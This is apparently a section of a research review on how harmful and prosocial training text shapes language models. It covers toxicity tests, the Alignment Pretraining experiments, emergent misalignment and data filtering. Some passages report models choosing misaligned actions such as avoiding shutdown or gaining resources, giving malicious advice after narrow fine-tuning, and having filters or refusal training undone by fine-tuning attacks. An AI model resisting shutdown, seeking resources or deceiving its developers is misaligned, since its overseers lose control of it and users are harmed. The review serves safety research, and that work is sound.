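In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) ran a test like Gehman and colleagues' on more recent models, though these too are well behind the current ones. They used Perspective and a set of toxic and non-toxic prompts from an existing benchmark. Two of the models came in both a base version and a post-trained "Instruct" version.

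| Model | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 98.4% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% |

It isn't entirely clear what these percentages measure. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but Gemma's expected maximum score after toxic prompts was 0.84, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The percentages more likely show how often a model wrote at least one toxic continuation, as in the 2020 study. The absolute values therefore can't show whether newer base models are more or less toxic than GPT-3.

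Comparisons within the table are more useful. The assistant version of Llama had about an eighth of the base model's rate after non-toxic prompts, but almost two thirds of it after toxic ones. Mistral shows the same pattern. The mixture model predicts roughly this if post-training lowers the weight on harmful text, because a strongly harmful context would undo much of the large reduction seen in neutral contexts. Post-training also teaches models to refuse, which the mixture model describes only crudely.

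### What a model writes when nothing prompts it

If disposition means behaviour without prompting, the natural test is to give a model as little context as possible. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) used short inputs that suggested no topic and found that each model family tended towards different subjects. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27% of the time and mathematics 25%. Llama models most often wrote literary text, DeepSeek models often wrote about religion, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice questions.

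Programming and mathematics make up less than half of the web, a smaller share than in GPT-OSS's output, so that output can't be a simple sample of web text. The developer's choice of data and later training have presumably shifted the mix. The harmful share of the web is a reasonable first guess at how often a base model trained almost entirely on web text will produce harmful text unprompted, but it is a poor guide to how a finished model behaves.

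A low rate of unprompted harm doesn't rule out a harmful disposition either. Suppose two models each write something deceptive in 2% of their outputs. One does so at random, because it is imitating a corpus in which 2% of the text is deceptive. The other is honest except when a lie would help it finish a task, which is true 2% of the time. They would score the same on an unprompted test, but only the second has a consistent tendency to deceive. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary what the model stands to gain from lying and check whether its rate of deception changes. None of the tests of toxic continuations does this, since they vary only the text the model is given to continue.

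## Whether harmful text shapes a model as readily as prosocial text

The objection that models should learn cruelty and fraud as readily as kindness assumes that a given amount of harmful text moves a model towards harm about as far as the same amount of prosocial text moves it away. Nothing in the training objective favours either kind of text. Two experiments have tried to shift similar models in both directions. One found that the models shifted more readily towards harm, and the other found the opposite.

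Percentages can mislead in such comparisons because a rate of 90% can rise by at most 10 points. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p, avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. They are zero when p is 50%, and each increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

### Training GPT-2 further in both directions

Gehman and colleagues continued pretraining one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic documents and another on about 150,000 toxic documents from OpenWebText. The table shows the chance of generating at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts.

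| Prompt | Original GPT-2 | After toxic text | After non-toxic text | Changes in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 93% | 9% | +3.3 and −1.6 |
| Non-toxic | 48% | 77% | 23% | +1.3 and −1.1 |
| Toxic | 88% | 96% | 59% | +1.2 and −1.6 |

Without a prompt, the toxic documents had twice the effect of the non-toxic ones. After toxic prompts, the non-toxic documents had the larger effect.

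Part of the unprompted gap comes from counting 25 attempts together. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a single passage is toxic rose from 1.6% to 10% in one case and fell from 1.6% to 0.4% in the other. These changes are +1.9 and −1.5 in log-odds, which is much closer to symmetric.

GPT-2's original training probably explains much of the rest. Perspective API flagged only 4.3% of its training documents as toxic, so the model had already learned most of what it could from non-toxic documents. If a model gives a toxic continuation a probability of q, a toxic example raises the log-odds of q with a gradient of size 1 − q, and a non-toxic example lowers them with a gradient of size q. (These are the sizes of the slopes of −ln q and −ln(1 − q) with respect to the log-odds.) The two gradients are equal in size when q is 50%, but the toxic example's is about 60 times as large when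 q is 1.6%.

The toxic documents therefore had an advantage from being rare on the web, and documents about another rare subject, such as falconry, would have had it too. Toxic continuations are less rare after a toxic prompt, which fits the smaller upward effect there. To find out whether toxic text has any effect beyond that of its rarity, researchers would have to start with a model trained on a roughly even mix of toxic and non-toxic text.

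### Good and bad examples of AI behaviour

Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, ran a much larger test. For *Alignment Pretraining*, its researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents in a stage called midtraining.

The researchers trained one model on only this ordinary mix. They trained a second on the mix plus documents in which AI systems behave badly, for example by deceiving their developers, and a third on the mix plus documents in which AI systems behave well. In both cases, the added documents made up about 1% of the training text. Language models wrote these documents in many forms, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. For a fourth model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI from the ordinary mix.

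They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. The misaligned action served a purpose an AI might have, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the extra documents described similar situations, with about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad examples per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

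| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had far more effect than bad ones. The good examples lowered the log-odds by 2.1, while the bad ones raised them by 0.24. The limits on how far the rate could move can't explain this difference, because it could have risen by 55 percentage points but fallen by only 45. On the held-out questions, the bad examples made almost no difference.

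The model trained on little text about AI chose the better action in 69% of the matched questions and 78% of the held-out ones. This gives Millidge's argument some support, so ordinary human text may favour decent conduct even in unfamiliar situations. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the questions and the answers, and the better answers may just have sounded more conventional.

The starting corpus also complicates this comparison. The web's discussion of AI apparently already contains plenty of bad behaviour, since removing that discussion reduced misaligned choices. Good examples were therefore less familiar to the model than bad ones, which repeated much of what it had read elsewhere. For GPT-2, toxic text was the less familiar kind. In each experiment, the less familiar text had the larger effect when the model wrote or chose without a toxic prompt.

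It is hard to tell how much of the gap novelty explains. The model's 45% rate on the test doesn't measure the probability it gave to AI systems misbehaving in articles and stories, which determines how much it learns from another such document. The fairest comparison would add good and bad examples separately to the corpus that has little discussion of AI. The researchers did this with good examples, and the misaligned rate fell from 31% to 4%, a change of −2.3 in log-odds. Their table of misalignment rates has no matching model trained with bad examples.

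### When the model reads the examples

Guessing would produce a rate of 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that bad examples only made the model's answers close to random. Results from models given the documents later in training show that bad examples can have a stronger effect. The table covers the questions with matching documents. With no extra documents, the rate was 44.7% before post-training and 34.9% after it.

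| Timing of the extra documents | Bad examples, base model | Good examples, base model | Bad examples, after post-training | Good examples, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 50.8% | 9.2% | 26.9% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 67.2% | 6.0% | 44.6% | 24.2% |
| Final 1% of training | 73.5% | 0.9% | 45.7% | 15.2% |

In the last row, the extra documents made up half of the text the model read in that final stretch. Bad examples moved the base model by +1.2 in log-odds and good ones by −4.5. Good examples still had the larger effect, but the ratio was under four to one, compared with about nine to one when the examples were included throughout training.

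The weak result for bad examples in the first row may be partly due to chance. That model's misaligned rate dropped substantially early in midtraining, although the share of bad examples in its text hadn't changed, and the researchers have no clear explanation. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so they couldn't repeat runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

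All the models then went through the same post-training, which included about 2.15 million example conversations. The benefit of good examples shrank but persisted, regardless of when the model had been trained on them. The model trained on bad examples throughout had a lower misalignment rate after post-training than the model trained on none (26.9% against 34.9%). One possible reason is that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it, which would fit experiments with text from the forum 4chan. But the models trained on bad examples late in training had a rate of about 45%, so exposure to bad behaviour doesn't reliably help.

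When models read the documents only in midtraining, bad and good examples had effects of nearly equal size after post-training (+0.4 and −0.5). The gap reappeared when the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless (+0.4 and −1.1). Good examples may therefore have a larger effect when the instructions also call for good behaviour, and a test without such instructions could miss part of it.

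### How far these results apply to human writing

The extra training documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe what AI systems do, and the test tells a model "You are an AI" and asks what it would do. A model can learn from such documents that AI systems are well behaved without becoming kinder in general. Results from a separate personality test suggest that the effect was fairly narrow. Documents showing well-behaved AI systems lowered the base model's scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people) but barely changed its scores for broader traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences.

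The synthetic articles are also quite unlike a racist rant or a phishing letter. They describe an AI's misconduct and often explain the reasons for it, whereas most abusive or fraudulent text on the web is itself misconduct. Nobody has run an experiment of this size that compared real abuse with real kindness.

The researchers also tested a less direct kind of prosocial text by rewriting classic novels to include a kind AI, such as an artificial companion for Huckleberry Finn. They added about 880 million tokens of these stories during midtraining, but the stories worked much less well than about 500 million tokens of direct descriptions of good behaviour. This could be a problem for Millidge's argument, because much of the care and honesty in human writing appears in passing, as it does in novels. Most of a story is plot and scenery, and a small model may not connect Huck's loyal companion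 with a choice about shutdown. The direct descriptions also resembled the test questions much more closely, so the comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of stories.

### Bad character from narrow bad data

Other experiments train models only on harmful examples but test a wider range of behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished assistant a small amount of further training on 6,000 requests for code answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

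In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible as the normal one, so the effect doesn't depend on overriding learned refusals.

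In datasets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. Those shares are far above the 2% to 4% of web pages that researchers usually count as toxic. The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because 6,000 examples at the end of training can have more influence than the same number in the middle of a web corpus.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's base model as it processed documents like those in its pretraining data, so the features it finds were present before the model became an assistant. One feature became more active after every kind of bad fine-tuning that caused broad misalignment. Strengthening it in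 the normal GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions made them behave better.

In web text, this feature responded most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". They think pretraining teaches a model many kinds of character, including villains. When the model is then fine-tuned on wrong answers, it can predict them by becoming more like a villain, and it picks up the villain's other habits too. In the mixture model, this means fine-tuning puts more weight on a component that pretraining already supplied. Reinforcement learning, in which the model gets only a score for each answer, also caused broad misalignment when the score rewarded wrong advice. A score carries very little information, so the model had probably learned the bad character already.

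This is good evidence that models learn bad characters from pretraining text. It doesn't show that a corpus with fewer such characters would produce a less susceptible model, because nobody has removed the relevant passages and retrained GPT-4o. Removing them would also be difficult. The passages that activated the feature most include a transcript of German airmen joking about their wartime attacks and a news report on an award for the year's worst sexist remarks. Both pages quote bad people without siding with them, so a filter that removes only toxic pages would probably keep both.

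Bad answers written by people affected models differently from synthetic ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of human writing, including insecure code from public projects and wrong answers to maths problems. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but mainly when they had also become incoherent. Models that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. Good human data had nearly the same effect as bad, and the toxic persona feature stayed mostly inactive. Ordinary human error may therefore be fairly harmless to a model's character. But none of these datasets was a collection of abuse or manipulation, so the experiment doesn't show how deliberately malicious text would affect a model.

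Later work has found that emergent misalignment is widespread but inconsistent. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Only about 22% of the combinations in their test set showed a clear increase in misbehaviour. Since some of the datasets were harmless by design, the figure for flawed data alone is probably higher. The choice of dataset mattered more than which model was used.

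Pretraining seems to influence which questions a model gives misaligned answers to after narrow fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on test questions before the fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Activations from the model when it had only been pretrained also helped predict this, which suggests that bad fine-tuning brings out weaknesses that were partly there already.

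Chen and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice tests, including the one in *Alignment Pretraining*. When they removed suspicious examples from a real set of training conversations, the resulting models did better on multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in open-ended conversations.

### Junk posts from Twitter

Training on insecure code or bad advice teaches a model to answer users badly. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) instead continued pretraining four small assistants on real posts from Twitter, now X. Their "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, reposts or replies. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, and every model then received the same brief instruction training.

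Junk posts lowered the models' scores on reasoning and long documents and changed their answers to a personality test. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on scales from 0 to 100. The last row shows the risk that the model will comply with harmful requests.

| Measure | Original model | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
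| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

About half of the increase in the psychopathy score also occurred with the control posts. The score did not rise steadily with the amount of junk, since a model trained on an even mix of junk and control posts scored 29.4, lower than the model trained on control posts alone. Because the score moved this much after training on long, unpopular posts, it is poor evidence that harmful content has changed a model's character.

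The increase in safety risk may have more to do with the posts' brevity than with their content. When Xing and colleagues separated their two criteria, length and popularity, training on short posts gave a risk score of 89.8, compared with 61.2 for long ones. Popular posts gave 71.2 and unpopular ones 64.8. Another version of the experiment came closer to testing content, using GPT-4o mini to pick out junk posts with superficial topics or attention-seeking language. Training on these gave a risk score of 84.4 on harmful requests, almost the same as the 83.8 for the posts it classed as good.

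Even after the researchers tried to repair the model with up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, its risk score stayed about 17 points worse than the original model's. This shows that a small amount of real web text can have a lasting effect on an assistant. The study doesn't test the symmetry claim, because it didn't train any models on especially kind posts, and most of the junk was trivial rather than cruel.

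### Why one kind of text might have more influence

One argument that harmful text shapes a model more readily than prosocial text is that learning one bad trait makes a model more likely to show others. For example, a model that learns to give bad car advice also becomes more likely to recommend crime, so a developer who lets in one kind of bad data may get many kinds of bad behaviour.

Training a model on one kind of good behaviour also seems to encourage others. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on correct answers. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced its share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of correct answers about health, an unrelated subject, reduced it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level even after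 more training.

GPT-4o was already a helpful assistant before it was trained on insecure code, so the good examples only had to restore its earlier behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show that good examples are about 40 times as powerful as bad ones. A fair comparison would need a model with a long history of bad behaviour and recent training on good examples, to test whether a few bad examples could undo that training.

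In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features in GPT-4o that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening some of these features made misaligned models behave well again, and the most effective one reduced misaligned answers to below 1%. But weakening many of the same features in the normal model did little to make it misbehave. The toxic persona features had effects in both directions, since strengthening them made the normal model misbehave and weakening them made misaligned models behave better. So weakening a model's helpful features isn't enough to make it malicious, and something also has to activate a bad character. This gives some reason to worry more about the presence of harmful text than about a shortage of prosocial text.

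The most effective helpful feature was most active on web pages that gave practical explanations and consumer advice in a tone rather like ChatGPT's, not on discussions of right and wrong. The assistant's good conduct may therefore come at least as much from the web's how-to guides as from its writing about values. However, post-training probably attached this feature to the assistant, so the feature's origin in such guides doesn't mean that the model learned to care about people from them.

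Harmful text may also have an advantage because it is rare, as GPT-2's results suggest. *Social Priors* (2026) tested how much antisocial text it takes to change a model's view of people. The researchers kept the amount of training text fixed and replaced part of the web text with documents that portray AI users as antisocial. When these documents made up 1% of the tokens, the model's endorsement of their picture of people reached 64.4%, compared with 13.3% after web text alone. This result counts against the argument that harmful text is too scarce to matter.

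The experiment used two sets of antisocial documents. At a share of 1%, both sets had the same effect on models' beliefs about people, but their effects on behaviour differed. In a test of how much money a model would send to someone else, models trained on one set sent an average of $4.38 and models trained on the other sent $5.41. A model's opinion of people is thus an unreliable guide to how generously it will treat them. Raising the share from 1% to 100% reduced the averages only modestly, to $3.51 and $4.88.

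The best argument for a prosocial advantage is that good behaviour, once learned, might resist later change. *Alignment Pretraining* offers some evidence of stability, but the stability isn't specific to good behaviour. After post-training, the researchers trained their models on another 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions. The models trained on examples of good behaviour kept their low rates of misaligned choices, but the other models mostly kept their rates too.

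Pretraining on good examples also didn't reliably protect models from bad data in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned their models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixes consistently did better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, even the model pretrained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI systems recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

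## What removing harmful text changes

Removing toxic text from the training data makes a base model write less toxic text, but may make it slightly worse at recognising toxic text. Filtering works much better against specialised knowledge, such as dangerous biology, than against a general willingness to do harm.

### How filters work

Blocklists are cheap to run but ignore meaning. Document classifiers take more computing power but allow for some context.

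*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined a keyword filter with a classifier to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pages in the pretraining corpus contained too few of these terms to need further review. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents reviewed the rest. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

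Both methods keep or discard whole pages, whereas a token-level filter works within a page. If a 1,000-token forum post contains a 20-token insult, a document filter must either keep the insult or discard 980 harmless tokens with it, while a token-level filter can remove only the insult. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested two versions of this approach. Loss masking leaves the unwanted tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking leaves the surrounding sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the unwanted tokens.

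Every classifier needs a threshold, and a lower one catches more harmful text but discards more harmless text. Suppose a page has a probability p of being harmful, keeping a harmful page costs h, and losing a harmless page costs v. Removing the page is worthwhile if p × h is greater than (1 − p) × v, which means

p > v / (v + h).

In a corpus where 4% of texts are toxic, a text with a Perspective score of 0.7 has about a 9% chance of being toxic. A developer who removes every text scoring above 0.7 therefore acts as if keeping a toxic text were about ten times as bad as losing a harmless one. Nobody knows in advance how bad each mistake really is, so researchers have to train models on data filtered at several thresholds and compare them.

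### Models trained at several thresholds

The main study of this kind, now fairly old, is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, varying the age, sources and filtering of the training text. They used C4 without its word-list filter and the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as books, research papers, code and web pages. Their toxicity filters removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective API.

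They tested toxic generation with Gehman and colleagues' prompts, counting how often at least one of 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. To test detection, they trained each model further on labelled examples of offensive text and measured how well it distinguished offensive from harmless text. They also tested the models on a wide range of question-answering datasets. The table gives the results for C4 and shows detection and question answering as changes from the unfiltered model.

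| Text removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output after toxic prompts | Toxic output after non-toxic prompts | Detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 84.3% | 41.9% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.3% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.1% |
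| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a listed word | 78.6% | 74.7% | 31.8% | −1.8% | – |
| The least toxic pages | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.6% |

The strictest filter reduced toxic output by more than half. If the 25 attempts are independent, the toxic share of single continuations fell from about 7.2% to 3.1% after toxic prompts and from 2.1% to 0.9% after non-toxic ones. The same threshold had less effect on the Pile, where the rate fell from 88.9% to 78.5% after toxic prompts and from 44.4% to 31.4% after non-toxic ones.

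Surprisingly, the models still produced a lot of toxic output after the filter had discarded 39% of C4. Perspective scored both the training documents and the models' output, so toxicity it fails to detect can't easily explain this. More likely, short insults remained in long documents with low overall scores.

The filters also removed far more than the 2% to 4% of web pages that Mendu and colleagues classify as toxic. The table gives shares of tokens, and highly toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average, so the 24% of tokens removed at a threshold of 0.5 may come from only about 10% of the documents. Even then, most of those documents were probably harmless.

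Detection scores fell only slightly until the strictest threshold. Most of the loss at that threshold came from a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers. On its hardest part, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The smaller losses at looser thresholds are less certain, because Longpre and colleagues' two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one detection test. The filter at 0.5 lowered that test's score by only 1.4 points. Still, the average detection score fell with each stricter threshold on both corpora, which would be unlikely by chance alone.

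The losses in question answering were also small. The full results show a 2.1% loss at the 0.5 threshold. The summary table lists 2.7%, which appears to be the figure for the 0.3 threshold. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the losses may simply come from having less text. By their stated settings, each model trained on about 185 billion tokens, so the model with the strictest filter trained as much as the others but on less varied text, repeating some of its 137 billion tokens.

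Removing the least toxic pages instead improved toxicity detection and question answering but increased toxic output. Longpre and colleagues concluded that pretraining should aim for good detection and leave reducing toxic output to later methods.

### Quality filters can increase toxic output

Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 with the quality classifier used for Google's PaLM model, which gives higher ratings to text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-rated 9% of the text improved question answering by 2.7% but increased toxic generation by 7.3%. Keeping only the best-rated 46% increased toxic generation by 9.6% and improved detection by 1.8%.

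Books may be part of the reason. In the Pile, they had high quality scores but about four times the average profanity. When Longpre and colleagues removed all the books, which made up 7% of the Pile, toxic generation fell by 6.2%. But removing the best-rated pages from C4 increased toxic generation by 9.7%, so high-quality but profane text can't be the whole explanation.

The effect also depends on the definition of quality, since FineWeb-Edu's educational filter made a model worse at predicting text from hateful forums. A developer therefore can't assume that a quality filter will have the same effect as a toxicity filter, or the opposite effect.

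### Penalising toxic tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested two filters, a word list and the toxicity classifier Detoxify, on models with up to about a billion parameters. They trained each model on a billion tokens from OpenWebText, repeated four times, and replaced the removed documents with clean ones. Confirming earlier findings, both filters reduced toxic output, and neither made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. This fits Longpre and colleagues' suggestion that much of the performance lost through filtering comes from having less text.

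Their own method, IF-Guide, looks for the training tokens that most encourage toxic output, whether or not those tokens are toxic themselves. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a piece of training text counted slightly more. The influence of one token is

−gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss on that token and H describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. The vector g is the gradient that makes toxic completions more likely, minus the gradient that makes harmless ones more likely. Without that subtraction, common words such as "the" get high scores because they help with any completion.

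Coalson and colleagues first tried a standard influence function, without the subtraction, to choose whole documents for removal. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half lowered it by 33% but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text. For IF-Guide, they instead kept the text, selected about 2% of its tokens and trained the model to avoid them. The training procedure minimises

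−Σ log p(ordinary token) + Σ log p(selected token),

so the model does better when it gives the selected tokens a low probability. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. DPO is a post-training method that teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. The first three columns give the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. The last gives perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better.

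| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Implicit toxicity, all prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 33.5% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
| Word list | 63.7% | 26.0% | 45.5% | 18.5 |
| Toxicity filter | 51.3% | 20.1% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| DPO | 69.2% | 17.4% | 40.6% | 19.1 |
| IF-Guide | 10.1% | 2.9% | 23.0% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide made a toxic continuation 6.8 to 10.4 times less likely in the four models that Coalson and colleagues trained from scratch, which is the basis for their headline claim of up to tenfold less toxicity. The average toxicity score of the worst continuation fell less, by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. These results may overstate the improvement, because the researchers used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the examples that guided the method and to score the results. When they used a different classifier to measure implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes,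 the improvement was only 2.4-fold. The method also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, though models that were already trained got almost no worse when fine-tuned this way.

One of Coalson and colleagues' tests suggests that their models encode toxic representations, although they write that the models don't. They calculated the difference between a model's activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts, then added or subtracted it while the model generated text. When they subtracted it from the IF-Guide model's activations, every prompt led to toxic output. The model had apparently learned to suppress toxic text but could still produce it.

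### Keeping dangerous biology out

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge so thoroughly that someone with full access to a model couldn't easily restore it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter discarded every document with enough blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final stage of higher-quality text. A weaker version used a classifier in the final stage to keep some harmless documents that the strong filter would have discarded.

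The models answered multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right, so questions that other models could answer from the options alone were removed. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 44% and the model with the weaker filter scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Their scores on a test of general knowledge were almost equal, at 45.7% and 44.7%. In a harder format that didn't let the models compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

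O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers have usually defeated earlier safeguards within a few hundred. They also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles how a model processes harmful subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

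Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt, as a web search might do. Combining fine-tuning with supplied text defeated every defence in the study. 305 million tokens is also a small amount of text in absolute terms, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a determined attacker may struggle to find good text. The biology documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

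### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering out generally harmful text has worked less well. Maini and colleagues found that an assistant trained only on safe text was sometimes easier to manipulate than an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter assistants, one filtered and one unfiltered. The filtered assistant was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

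O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Facts about a virus are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, is more like a style of response. It doesn't depend on particular facts, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text or from a few examples in a prompt.

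The two experiments are hard to compare directly. The biology models were larger and had no assistant training, and the attacks on them were meant to recover facts rather than to make the models comply with requests. A better test would give one filtered model assistant training, then measure both how accurately it answers questions about a dangerous subject and how often it complies with requests for help with that subject.

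Other evidence supports the distinction, at least for lasting effects. An attacker who fine-tunes a model to restore missing knowledge has to supply the facts, whereas one who wants to remove its refusals only has to train it to comply. With a little training, Orgad and colleagues restored most of the harmful answers they had suppressed. Coalson and colleagues brought back toxic output without any training.

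But filtering can change a propensity when nobody is trying to restore it. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter more than halved toxic output, and in *Alignment Pretraining*, a model trained on little discussion of AI chose misaligned actions less often. O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is therefore more convincing for what survives an attack than for a model's default behaviour.

How widely material is scattered may matter as much to filtering as whether it counts as knowledge. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases in English documents. French depends on precise information, yet choosing English documents didn't keep it out. Toxic language is also scattered, through novels, news reports and arguments. Advanced virology is mostly confined to technical papers, which makes it unusually easy to filter out.

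Filtering probably prevents some kinds of manipulation better than others. It could keep a model from learning the address of a fake trading service or the details of a particular fraud, because few pages contain them. It is much less likely to stop a model from writing a reassuring letter that tells a lie, because the model can learn the same style from honest letters.

### Removing a subject token by token

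Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering could remove a larger subject, medicine, while keeping closely related biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, the tool Wang and colleagues used to find a "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. About 600 of the autoencoder's features responded to medical ideas. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated any of them. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

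For the largest model, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder worsened its predictions of medical text as much as cutting its computing power 7,000-fold. Document filtering was equivalent to a cut of about 30-fold. Both methods worked better on larger models. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, lost slightly in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

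Token filtering also offered a better trade-off at different thresholds. When both methods damaged medical predictions equally, the token filter did less harm to predictions about biology. These results support the idea that filtering keeps knowledge out, although medicine was only a stand-in for dangerous subjects and the models were small.

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering medical text out of a model's training data makes it harder to teach the model to refuse medical questions. They trained assistants to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model trained without medical tokens refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost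 as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think that the model learned to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, so it could refuse a medical question because the words were new, without understanding it. Another test fits this explanation. The filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. They could therefore learn to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble refusing only the ones about infectious disease.

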